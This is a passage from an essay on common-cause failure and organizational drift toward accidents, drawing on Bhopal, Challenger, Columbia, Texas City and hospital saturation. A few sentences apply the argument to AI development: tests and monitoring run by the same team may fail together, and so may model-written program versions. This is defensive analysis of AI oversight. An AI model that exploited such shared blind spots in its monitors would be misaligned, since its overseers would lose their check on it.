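The weak point of the method is the value of β, which usually comes from judgment because common-cause failures are too rare to count at one site. Humphreys's 1987 checklist grades an installation on eight factors and gives a β of 0.30 for the worst grade on all of them and 0.001 for the best. Procedures carry the most weight, and going from the best grade to the worst on that factor alone adds 0.06. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses 37 questions and gives a β between 0.01 and 0.10 for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that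 many of its questions are ambiguous, that nobody explains the scores, and that improving on one or two items doesn't change the result.

Longer intervals between tests make all these figures worse:

| Arrangement | Tested every year | Tested every three years |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Two alarms, unrelated failures | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Two alarms, 10% of failures shared | 0.008 | 0.04 |
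| Two alarms, 30% of failures shared | 0.017 | 0.06 |

For two alarms that share 10% of their failures, the three-year figure is (0.9 × 0.3)² / 3 + 0.1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.0243 + 0.015 = 0.039. The exact value is about 0.034, because the approximation is less accurate over longer intervals. Tripling the interval triples the contribution of common causes but multiplies the contribution of separate failures by nine. The second alarm therefore helps less when tests are less frequent. It makes a failure 6.5 times less likely with yearly tests, but less than four times with three-year tests.

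### Separate teams, the same mistakes

Two systems have less in common if different people build them to different designs. This is especially attractive for software, since every copy of a program contains the same bugs. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several teams write the same program without talking to each other. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, a system of three or five fairly reliable programs is far more reliable than any one of them.

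In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Leveson, an engineer, later objected that the Swiss cheese model assumes independent barriers. Knight and Leveson asked students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student worked alone from the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a program that others had already tested heavily.

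Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 127 times expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programs written in Virginia and California also shared mistakes. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular California program failed in every one of those cases, so it would have been worthless as a backup. Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which is true in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. Several forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways.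 Asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave very similar answers, which suggests that the difficulty of the problem was the coupling factor.

The experiment has obvious weaknesses. Most of the programmers had less than a year's work experience, the programs were short, and there was only one problem. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The two researchers concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than the theory promises, not that they are useless. People who assume independence are now expected to justify it. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence for the most reliable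 software, because its failures are too rare to observe.

Cost used to limit the method, but AI language models can now write extra versions of a program cheaply. *Reliability via N-version programming* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started to experiment with producing many versions. If one model writes them all, they could easily have more in common than the students' programs did. Different safety techniques for AI may likewise share blind spots.

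### Bhopal

On the night of December 2–3, 1984, a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that boils easily. The factory belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Water had entered tank 610, which held about 41 tonnes of MIC, and the reaction produced enough heat and pressure to open a safety valve. IChemE's *Lessons Learned Database* gives an official toll of 2,153 dead and mentions unofficial estimates above 16,000. FABIG's *Union Carbide India Ltd (UCIL), Bhopal, India, 02 December 1984* gives 3,787 dead and 574,366 injured.

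The factory had several defenses against such a release. A refrigeration plant was supposed to keep the MIC at about 0°C to slow any reaction, and an alarm was supposed to sound if the tank warmed up. Escaping gas should have gone to a scrubber, a tower that neutralized it with caustic soda, or to a flare that burned it. The table shows their state that night. Most of the dates come from Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation.

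| Defense | State on the night | Since | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Shut down, tank at 15–20°C | June 1984 | To save money |
| Temperature alarm | Disconnected | June 1984 | Refrigeration was off, and nobody reset the alarm for a warmer tank |
| Nitrogen pressure in tank 610 | Missing until that evening | October 22 | A valve probably leaked |
| Scrubber | On standby, manual start only | October 23 | MIC production had stopped |
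| Flare | Out of service | Unknown | Maintenance on a corroded pipe |

The sources agree that the refrigeration, scrubber and flare were not in normal service, but they differ on details. FABIG says the scrubber was shut down three weeks before the accident, while the company's date is almost six weeks before. When the leak began, a supervisor started the scrubber's pumps. The flow gauge showed no flow, although investigators later thought the liquid had probably been flowing. By the company's figures, the tank was 70% full. Macleod, a chemical engineer who visited the site, says in *Impressions of Bhopal* (2014) that it was over 80% full and that the design limit was 50%.

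The biggest dispute is over how the water got in. Macleod counts at least four theories. The Indian government's scientists concluded that it came from a routine washing of pipes, because workers had not inserted the metal plate that should have blocked the way to the tanks. Critics reply that the water pressure was too low and that there were closed valves between the pipes and the tank. A study that Union Carbide commissioned concluded that a disgruntled worker had connected a hose to the tank, on circumstantial evidence that everyone on the shift disputes. Water may also have seeped in over several weeks, or somebody may have mistaken a water line for a nitrogen line. Macleod thinks it is now too late to know.

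The sabotage theory would have spared Union Carbide much of the blame, so the company's evidence for it deserves suspicion. Its admissions about the missing safeguards are more believable, although they also suited a parent company that could blame its subsidiary. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, executives said that running the plant without refrigeration broke Union Carbide's own standards.

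The safeguards matter under any of the four theories because they were meant to limit the damage however the reaction started. Macleod judges that working defenses would have prevented the catastrophe or made it much less severe. The company accepted in its report, quoted in Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide 03*, that a colder tank would have left considerably more time to act. It is less clear how much the scrubber could have done. The National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) says only that it should have neutralized some of the gas.

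If four defenses were each out of service one day in ten for unrelated reasons, all four would be out together about one day in 27 years. At Bhopal, refrigeration, alarm, scrubber and flare were all out of normal service at once, and the reasons were related. The plant was losing money, and Macleod describes a series of savings that ended in 1983 with deep cuts to staff, maintenance and training. In October 1984 the unit that made MIC shut down because the factory had enough in stock. The managers seem to have regarded the danger as mostly over, although more than 80 tonnes of MIC remained in the tanks. This belief was also a common cause of the outages. Stopping a hazardous process makes a repair safe only if the hazard is gone too.

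*The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (Bloch and Vaughen, 2024) explains how workarounds made the defenses even more dependent on one another. Union Carbide's standard called for stainless steel vent pipes, because rust makes MIC turn into a solid that clogs pipes and valves. The Indian plant used cheaper carbon steel, which was defensible in principle because a constant flow of nitrogen through the pipes would keep out the damp air that causes rust. Then staff stopped using the pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks, presumably because they were unreliable, and pushed it out with nitrogen pressure instead. To build up the pressure, they had to close the vent valve, which interrupted the flow of nitrogen through the pipes. The pipes rusted and clogged, and staff began to wash them regularly with water, even though water had to be kept out of the tanks.

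Each step solved a problem, but a leaking vent valve could now stop production and let in contamination. In the days before the accident, staff could not get tank 610 to hold pressure, probably because solid MIC had jammed a valve. Nobody had tried to move the tank's contents for weeks, so staff found the fault only when they needed the valve.

The nitrogen workaround probably also hid the final warning. The designers meant the tank to stay just above atmospheric pressure, but the new method needed nearly twice atmospheric pressure, so staff were used to high readings. On the last evening the pressure rose from 1.1 to 1.7 bar in 40 minutes, across a shift change. With no temperature alarm to alert him, the incoming operator saw a reading within the accepted range and assumed it was normal.

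Staff had switched off the refrigeration and knew that the flare was out, so most of these failures were not dormant in the strict sense. Someone knew about each gap, but the plant kept storing MIC as though the remaining defenses were enough. A failure can be dormant for an organization as a whole even if somebody knows about each part of it.

### Why strain doesn't show in the records

Postponing tests is a tempting way to save money or staff time, and it can also make the fault statistics look better. A company with ten alarms like the one in the example finds about one dead alarm a year if it tests them yearly. If it switches to testing every three years, it finds none in the first two years and two or three at the end of the third. During those first two years, a manager who counts the faults found would conclude that the alarms had become more reliable.

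The same shortage also gives the defenses more in common. One technician now looks after two systems that used to have a technician each, and brings the same habits and too little time to both. If this raises the share of failures that affect both alarms from 10% to 30%, and the interval between tests grows from one year to three, the chance that both alarms are dead rises almost eightfold, from 0.008 to 0.06. Yet the company still owns the same two alarms and may never have had a fire.

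These figures depend on an assumed β, and organizations rarely know their own. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size, because both changes move the risk in the same direction. Fewer tests can still be the right choice where testing is dangerous or wears out the equipment.

Developers of advanced AI have no failure rates to put into these formulas, but they can still make the mistake that the beta factor corrects. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) finds that public attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events. A developer that multiplies the chance that its tests miss a problem by the chance that its monitoring misses it too assumes that the two fail for unrelated reasons, even if the same overworked team runs both.

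## How cost cutting moves an organization closer to an accident

The managers at Bhopal made a series of savings that together removed most of the factory's protection. Jens Rasmussen, the Danish engineer whose approach Reason's critics preferred, tried to explain why changes at hazardous plants so often make them more dangerous. If the changes were random, some would make the plants safer.

### Three boundaries and two pressures

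Rasmussen (1997) notes in *Risk management in a dynamic society* that instructions never settle every detail of a job, so staff decide for themselves how fast to go, what to do first and how carefully to check. These choices vary from day to day, and he compares the variation to the random movement of molecules in a gas.

His model shows an organization's current way of working as a point on a map, which later writers call the operating point. Three boundaries enclose it:

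- the boundary of financial failure, beyond which the organization cannot pay for the way it works;
- the boundary of overwork, beyond which staff cannot or will not keep up;
- the boundary of acceptable performance, beyond which an accident can happen.

A bus depot might have five mechanics who inspect the brakes and then test-drive each bus. One mechanic retires, and the managers save money by not replacing him. The other four work late for a few weeks, then stop test-driving buses unless a driver has complained, which lets them get home on time. The managers have moved the depot away from financial failure and the mechanics have moved it away from overwork, but together these changes have brought it closer to an accident.

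Rasmussen calls the two pressures a cost gradient and an effort gradient. Saving money usually means more work for somebody, but skipping a check saves both money and effort, so both pressures push people toward it. A safety campaign can push the other way, though Rasmussen thinks it works only as long as somebody keeps it up.

Overlapping defenses hide this movement, as they hide the loss of any single defense. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which the person taking it usually doesn't know. Rasmussen's example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, the ferry that sailed with its bow doors open. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and the ferry company allowed too many passengers aboard, all of which made the ship less stable. The company's operations managers also set a tight schedule and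 moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the dock did not suit it. Each group was trying to keep its own costs down, and none could see how all these decisions combined.

Reason holds that trouble usually starts with decisions by senior managers, but Rasmussen holds that an organization can get into the same trouble through the normal efforts of many people, without anyone making a decision that looks bad. He also argues that preventing the error that set off an accident would only have delayed it, because another ordinary slip would have set it off later.

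Rasmussen's evidence for his argument is thin. He cites court reports on Bhopal, Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, and says they show a steady migration toward accident under competitive pressure. Like Reason, he looks only at disasters and has no comparison group. Chernobyl also fits his argument poorly, because a Soviet state power station had no competitors, although its staff may have been in a hurry for other reasons.

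### Why the last boundary is hard to see

An organization's accounts show how close it is to financial failure, and its staff can feel how tired they are, but nobody has a comparable measure of how close it is to an accident. In *Going solid*, a paper on hospitals, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) say that only accidents give unambiguous information about where the accident boundary lies.

Organizations therefore set a limit somewhat short of where they think the boundary is, which Cook and Rasmussen call the marginal boundary. When staff notice that they have crossed this limit unintentionally, they hurry back and often record a near miss. But they also cross it deliberately, for example when a ward takes one more patient than its own rules allow. Usually nothing bad happens, so the limit starts to look overcautious, and people gradually accept a looser one. A painful, well-publicized accident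 moves the limit back in one step, after which it can gradually loosen again.

The fire alarm from the earlier calculations shows why experience corrects this so poorly. Suppose that a serious fire starts in the building once in 20 years on average. With yearly tests, the alarm has a 5% chance of being dead, so a fire without a working alarm should happen about once in 400 years. If the owner tests only every three years, that chance rises to 15%, and such a fire should happen about once in 133 years. The danger has tripled, but the chance of getting through the next ten years without such a fire has fallen only from 98% to 93%. The owner will probably see no such fire in either case, and so can learn almost nothing from those ten years about whether the longer interval was wise.

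In this example, the danger rises steadily with the interval, so there is no sharp boundary. A sharp boundary better describes a tank that overflows or a ship that capsizes. For much other work, the model is easier to defend if "boundary" means the level of risk that people would refuse if they knew about it.

Cook and Rasmussen add that an organization's distance from an accident is only part of the danger, because some organizations move in small steps and others in sudden jumps, especially once they have no slack left. The most reliable organizations keep their limits fairly fixed, and their staff agree on where the organization stands. In the least reliable, staff disagree about this and are astonished when an accident happens. Cook and Rasmussen describe these differences but don't measure them, and they admit that few results existed on how to locate a real hospital on the map.

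Rasmussen advised finding the boundaries of safe operation, making them visible and letting staff practice near them. He distrusted adding a safety margin, because people adapt to the extra protection and use it up. For example, drivers with better brakes may brake later. He also thought that working close to a known limit could be safer than requiring a large margin that erodes unpredictably. He wrote that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel," so this approach depends on somebody measuring the right thing.

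### Challenger and Columbia

People can also loosen a limit while measuring carefully and following every rule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this when she studied the records of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch on January 28, 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, should have formed a seal.

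Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, recounts how engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, first found damage to an O-ring in 1981. They had expected none, so they analyzed the damage, thought they had fixed the cause and found no damage after the next flight. When the damage came back, tests suggested that the second ring would hold if the first one failed, so they classed the joint as an acceptable risk. Over the following years they accepted more and more damage, each time with better tests to support the decision. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which people find that something is not performing as the design predicted and reinterpret it as acceptable.

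The engineers were not careless. The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle, all its parts produced surprises, and the engineers learned most about it by inspecting it after flights. But the second ring gave less protection than it seemed to, because both rings were made of the same rubber and faced the same cold. The night before the launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their hastily prepared charts contradicted one another, and NASA managers objected. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended launching. When NASA asked whether anyone had more to say, nobody spoke. The engineers who still objected didn't know that people at the other sites were preparing to cancel the launch.

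Vaughan concluded from the records that managers had followed the usual rules in a situation for which those rules were wrong. Many people at the time believed that the managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. To get the shuttle approved, NASA's leaders had earlier promised Congress that it would nearly pay for itself by flying often, so a delay required clear proof of danger. Vaughan says the problem was the schedule, not money for redesigning the hardware. A tight budget therefore affected safety by obliging NASA to fly often.

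Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle in a similar way. In January 2003, about a minute after Columbia launched, a piece of foam insulation broke off its fuel tank and hit the wing. On February 1, the heat of re-entry got in through the damage, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on earlier flights and caused only minor damage, so NASA treated it as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked several times for satellite photographs of the wing. According to Vaughan, the manager in charge refused some requests because they had not gone through the proper channels, and others because taking the pictures would delay the next launch and "there is nothing we can do anyway".

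The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also described a decade in which the shuttle budget lost roughly 40% of its purchasing power, NASA handed much of the work to a contractor, and safety staff depended for funding on the program they were supposed to check. These changes weakened independent criticism more than any other defense. More money might not have produced the photographs that engineers requested, since the request needed only a manager's approval. But the cuts help explain why the schedule had become so tight and why nobody with enough authority was independent of it.

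### Texas City

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on March 23, 2005, killed 15 people and injured 180. It is better documented than most accidents and more directly connected to spending. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that workers restarting a unit after maintenance had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling as the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid escaped into a drum of 1950s design with no flare to burn off the vapor, then shot out of the stack above it. An idling truck probably ignited the cloud. Those who died were contractors in or near trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

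The Texas City refinery belonged to Amoco until Amoco merged with BP in 1999. Its fixed costs fell by 52% between 1992 and 1999, and its maintenance spending fell by 41%. After the merger, BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25%. The head of one refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target.

Several of the defenses that failed in 2005 had fewer people, less time or less money than before. The central training department had shrunk from 28 staff to eight, and operators had no simulator for practicing startups. A staffing review had recommended an extra control room operator for every startup of this unit, but BP didn't provide one. The operators on duty had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. Managers knew that the tower's level gauge was faulty but restarted the unit without repairing it.

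BP could hardly complain of a lack of warning:

| When | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An internal study counted more than 80 releases of flammable material in two years and raised the possibility of a major accident | Extra spending mostly went to infrastructure such as tanks and docks, with less for the units where accidents were likeliest |
| 2003 | The part of the refinery that later exploded scored below the minimum on 22 of 24 measures of maintenance | Pressure to reduce spending continued |
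| March 2004 | A worn pipe burst and started a fire that cost $30 million | Managers concentrated on making workers follow rules |
| September 2004 | Hot water and steam killed two workers | Managers kept the same approach |
| January 2005 | A survey of 1,080 employees found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" | Executives considered stepping in, but held back because injury rates had improved |
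| Early 2005 | The site's own safety plan said it would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months | The unit exploded in March |

During this period, BP's refining executives in London asked for another 25% cut in the 2005 budget. The head of the Texas City refinery argued that this was too deep and won back less than half of it.

Rasmussen's remark about measuring channels applies to BP. The company tracked the rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, which was low and improving, but paid little attention to process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. In the refinery's bonus scheme, cost targets counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and in 2003–2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. The refinery used to tie bonuses to how promptly staff completed process safety repairs and other follow-up work. After it dropped that measure in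 2003, the share of this work completed fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Over the same two years, leaks and spills rose from 399 to 607 a year.

BP also appointed its own inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its members included Nancy Leveson, a critic of Reason's model, and Douglas Wiegmann, who had helped turn that model into a classification of human error in aviation. The panel concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for proof that its processes were safe, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal. It found this mistake at all five of BP's US refineries. It also found that BP had missed its chance to learn from serious incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, where BP's own investigators had already criticized the company's emphasis on short-term savings.

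BP rejected the claim that budget cuts had harmed safety. According to *CSB*, an EHS Today article on the Board's findings, a spokesman pointed out that BP's own accident report didn't name funding as a root cause. Some evidence supported the company. Maintenance spending at Texas City rose by a third in 2003 and 2004, and an industry comparison showed that the refinery spent more on maintenance than others of its size and complexity. Some of the danger also predated the cuts, since Amoco had replaced the drum with a similar one in 1997 when it could have added a flare.

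These facts support BP's case less than they seem to. A large part of the extra maintenance money went to breakdowns, which are more common in a neglected plant, so total spending is a poor measure of how well a company maintains its defenses. Also, in 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the drum to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option.

Texas City also complicates Rasmussen's model, because the refinery was far from financial failure. In 2004 it made over $1 billion, the most in its history and more than any other BP refinery. The pressure to cut costs came from targets that executives set, partly by comparing the refinery's costs with those of its rivals. Cost cutting can therefore move even a very profitable organization closer to an accident.

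### Nimrod XV230

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that leaking fuel had most probably touched a hot air duct. This hazard came from design changes made decades earlier, and cost cuts in the years before the fire weakened the people and procedures that should have found it.

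The Ministry of Defence had told the organization that supported its aircraft to cut costs by 20% over about five years, and had repeatedly reorganized it in that time. Haddon-Cave found that the cuts and reorganizations distracted managers from airworthiness. During these years BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a document that is supposed to identify an aircraft's hazards and show that each is under control. The company left about 40% of the hazards open, and the ministry accepted the work without noticing. Many people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years.

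There were warnings before the Nimrod accident too. In 1998 an airworthiness review team described a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands, and in 2004 a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod. But the Nimrod Review blamed poor work and poor leadership as well as the cuts, and a careless safety case might have missed the hazard even with a larger budget. The safety case itself probably did some harm, because an organization with a finished document has less reason to keep looking for hazards.

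### Comparisons with organizations that had no disaster

All three inquiries began with a catastrophe, so, like Reason's evidence, they are subject to hindsight bias and lack a comparison group. The best recent studies that compare organizations come from hospitals.

In a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA, Sneha Kannan, Joseph Bruch and Zirui Song looked at 51 US hospitals that private-equity firms had bought. Such firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit some years later, so they have strong reasons to cut costs. The researchers matched these hospitals with 259 similar ones that private-equity firms had not bought, and used the records of patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. They then compared changes over time:

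effect = (after − before at the bought hospitals) − (after − before at the others)

Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that affected all hospitals, such as a new treatment or a bad flu season. At the bought hospitals, falls, infections and other harms that patients suffer in the hospital rose by about 25% compared with the level expected from the matched hospitals, or roughly five extra cases for every 10,000 stays. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that staff insert into large veins, went up even though the bought hospitals inserted fewer of these lines.

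The same study found slightly fewer deaths in the bought hospitals, and no difference by 30 days after patients left. The bought hospitals may have had fewer deaths because they treated somewhat younger patients and transferred more of them to other hospitals. A 2025 follow-up by Kannan and colleagues in the Annals of Internal Medicine found that after the purchases, salary spending in emergency departments fell by nearly a fifth compared with the matched hospitals, and emergency department deaths rose by about 13%, or roughly seven more for every 10,000 visits.

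This is much better evidence than an inquiry's findings, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the cuts. A new owner also changes managers, prices, services and debts. Private-equity firms choose which hospitals to buy, and matching can account only for differences that appear in the records. Falls in hospital wards are also far more common than refinery explosions and may have different causes.

The main study of industry as a whole is by the economists Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw, published in the Journal of Finance in 2016. They linked injury records from US workplaces to the finances of the companies that owned them. Injury rates were higher at companies with more debt, rose when cash ran short, and fell when companies received extra cash. Some of the extra cash came from events unrelated to safety, so poor safety is unlikely to have caused the money trouble. These results support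 the idea that companies short of money spend less on safety. But Cohn and Wardlaw measured injuries to workers, as BP did at Texas City, and the injury rate can improve while the danger of an explosion grows, so their results cannot show that major accidents become more likely.

Airlines offer a more direct test because their accidents are the disasters we want to explain. In a 1990 study of 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that lower profits were associated with more accidents in the following period, mainly among smaller carriers. Later studies have given mixed results. The weak correlation at large airlines might mean that regulators watch struggling carriers closely enough to keep financial trouble from affecting safety, or only that crashes are so rare that even decades of data contain too few to reveal an effect.

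### Which cuts look dangerous

The best-supported danger is cutting staff while the workload stays the same. The hospital comparisons point to it, and it happened in the training department and control room at Texas City. Stringfellow, Dierks and Leveson, in *Healthcare Industry Incentive Structures Pressure System Operators to Operate in a High-risk Risk State*, describe how it works in operating rooms. A hospital that needs money books more operations than its staff can handle, and surgeons respond by rushing or working without an anesthesiologist.

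Stringfellow and colleagues also simulated what happens when insurers refuse to pay for treating complications, a policy meant to make hospitals more careful. The simulated hospitals lost revenue, booked still more patients to make up for it, and harmed more of them. This result depends on assumptions about how hospitals react, and real ones might react differently, but it is a reason for caution about fining an organization that is already overstretched.

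Cuts to inspection and repair are probably as dangerous, but the evidence comes from inquiries, such as the one at Texas City, and from calculations like the one for the fire alarm. The harm may come years later, so a short study could miss it. The consultants who surveyed Texas City noticed that managers there also overlooked delayed harm, because injuries counted against them immediately, while the results of poor maintenance might not appear until someone else was in charge.

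Cutting every department's budget by the same percentage is particularly worrying because it could make several safeguards fail for the same reason (common-cause failure). No study in this group tests this directly, so the evidence comes from engineers' calculations and a few cases such as Bhopal and BP.

A regulator or ministry can also push an organization toward an accident by setting targets, without changing its budget. Williams (2011), in *Developing a System Resilience Approach to the Improvement of Patient Safety*, studied two English public hospitals during busy winter months and had to add a fourth boundary to Rasmussen's map, which a hospital crosses when it fails to meet government targets.

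Some evidence suggests that an organization can stay safe while short of money. Vaughan compared NASA with US air traffic control, which was also underfunded for decades and had old equipment and too few staff. When the authorities merged two radar centers near Boston in 2004, controllers struggled to hear one another in the large new room, and the first two who tried to learn the busier airspace failed. Controllers and managers then redesigned the room, rearranged the work and changed the pay. Unlike Thiokol's engineers, the controllers had a union and a legal right to a say in new technology, which Vaughan credits with keeping the system safe despite the shortages.

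Vaughan's comparison of air traffic control with the shuttle program has limits, because airplanes are a standard technology while the shuttle was experimental, and because she chose air traffic control as an example of success. In January 2025, after her article appeared, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people, while one controller was handling work that two often shared. Staff who can object and improvise may make up for a shortage for many years, but not indefinitely.

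Some savings are harmless or even helpful, such as closing a hazardous unit that nobody needs and removing its dangerous contents. To tell these from dangerous cuts, a manager has to ask which defenses depended on the money. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the Texas City refinery had no effective way of assessing such changes. It called on the federal workplace safety agency to make refineries and chemical plants evaluate the safety effects of mergers, reorganizations, job cuts and budget cuts.

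## What happens when spare capacity runs out

Rasmussen's map shows when an organization is close to overwork, but not what happens once it is overworked. US air traffic controllers kept their system safe through decades of shortages, while other organizations collapsed suddenly after years of good results. Resilience engineering researchers try to explain the difference by studying what lets people handle more demand than they planned for, and what happens when their spare capacity runs out.

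### The ability to stretch

Resilience engineers assume that resources are always finite and conditions never stop changing. No plan covers everything, because whoever wrote it had limited time and knowledge, and the world has changed since then. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, even says that all systems operate in degraded modes. If so, knowing that an organization is in a degraded mode tells us little about how much danger it is in, and it is more useful to ask how much more trouble it could absorb.

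Woods credits Hollnagel with the idea that resilience is something a system does, which is why he calls it a verb. It includes four abilities:

- anticipating, which means seeing early signs of trouble and adapting before it grows;
- synchronizing, which means adjusting how people in different roles coordinate as events speed up;
- being ready to respond, which means having people and equipment that can move at short notice before anyone knows what the surprise will be;
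- learning proactively, which means studying surprises that people handled well, without waiting for a disaster.

Front-line staff do much of this work, and their managers rarely see it. When a nurse notices that the next ward is struggling and lends it a colleague for an hour, no record shows what this prevented. Woods observes that skilled adaptation makes hard work look easy. From a distance, the colleague's spare hour looks like waste, and a manager who needs to save money may cut it.

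Woods says organizations give three reasons for not investing in this ability: serious trouble is rare, their record is improving, and when staff responded badly it was because they broke the rules. He thinks all three are wrong. The last worries him most, because the usual remedy is stricter enforcement, and staff who fear punishment for improvising take less initiative and help other departments less.

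Woods also argues that efficiency makes sudden collapse more likely. An airline that schedules every aircraft and crew to the minute can run more flights on a normal day, but it has no idle crew to send when something unexpected happens. Average performance improves, but a larger share of the remaining failures are big ones. He points to airlines that suffered heavy losses when a computer outage left them unable to manage their flights.

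### Three ways to break down

A system is brittle if its performance collapses once events push it past its limits. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, Woods calls the opposite quality graceful extensibility, the ability to extend one's capacity when a surprise challenges those limits. After a train crash, for instance, an emergency department that can no longer work normally might call in off-duty staff, treat patients in corridors and send minor cases elsewhere so that it can still treat the people who would otherwise die.

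As a department nears saturation, it has less capacity to absorb extra demand, so an event it could handle easily one day can be disastrous on another. Woods wants managers to track the risk of saturation by comparing their remaining capacity with what present and approaching demands will require.

Woods and Matthieu Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* identifies three ways this ability breaks down. Its examples come from urban firefighting and crisis management, but the patterns are general.

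Staff or machines can compensate for a growing problem until they run out of ways to do so and fall behind events, and then performance collapses. Woods and Branlat call this decompensation. For example, when ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can hold the plane level by steering against the ice harder and harder. The pilots see a level plane until the autopilot reaches its limit, and they could get an earlier warning only by watching how hard it was working.

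Groups **work at cross-purposes** when each does what makes sense for its own job but makes another group's job harder. If every ward in a hospital holds back a bed for its own emergencies, each ward is better prepared, but new patients pile up in the emergency department.

**Clinging to outdated methods.** People keep using an approach that used to work and explain away evidence that conditions have changed. Woods's example is NASA's handling of falling foam before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

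A shock could start all three at once. Suppose a company loses a third of its staff in a month. The remaining staff work longer hours, so output holds up and nobody outside sees a problem. Each team protects its own deadlines and stops answering other teams' questions. Managers have less time to think, so they fall back on the procedures they wrote for the old workforce. Normal output in the first weeks after a shock is therefore weak evidence that a company has recovered.

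### Hospitals that "go solid"

Cook and Rasmussen described a saturated hospital as having "gone solid", a term nuclear power operators use for a steam boiler that has completely filled with water. A boiler is manageable as long as it contains both water and steam, because steam compresses and so cushions changes in pressure. Without steam, the boiler suddenly becomes hazardous and hard to control.

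Their main example comes from a large hospital in an American city where the intensive care unit and the ordinary wards had been full for several weeks. Near the end of a routine operation on patient A, a nurse called the recovery room to say he was coming. The recovery room was full, so staff there put the transfer on hold. One of its places held patient B, who should have gone straight to intensive care, but there was no bed for him there. One of the intensive care beds held patient C, who was well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed that C needed held patient D, who was ready to go home and waiting for a relative to collect him.

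A late car ride had therefore held up a surgical team several departments away. In a hospital with a few empty beds, nobody outside D's ward would have noticed the delay. Departments normally have their own staff and some spare room, so each can absorb the others' problems. Once they are all full, none can move a patient until another makes room, and a small event in one affects all the others.

The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Nurses and administrators matched each new surgical patient with a patient they expected to leave that day. Senior managers began deciding individual bed allocations and surgery start times, and the hospital created a new nursing post to manage beds. These measures kept patients moving but required every forecast to be right. In another case that Cook and Rasmussen describe, surgeons had become used to starting before a bed was free, assuming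 one would open up. They had to cancel an operation after the patient was under anesthesia because the patient due to leave intensive care had gotten worse.

Staff also began to protect themselves. Some exaggerated how sick their patients were to get more nurses, or claimed that an empty bed was still being cleaned. Others delayed moving patients who were ready to leave intensive care, so that the beds would come free just in time for their own next patients. Each tactic helped the person who used it but prolonged the shortage, an example of working at cross-purposes. These tactics also gave managers false information about how full the hospital was.

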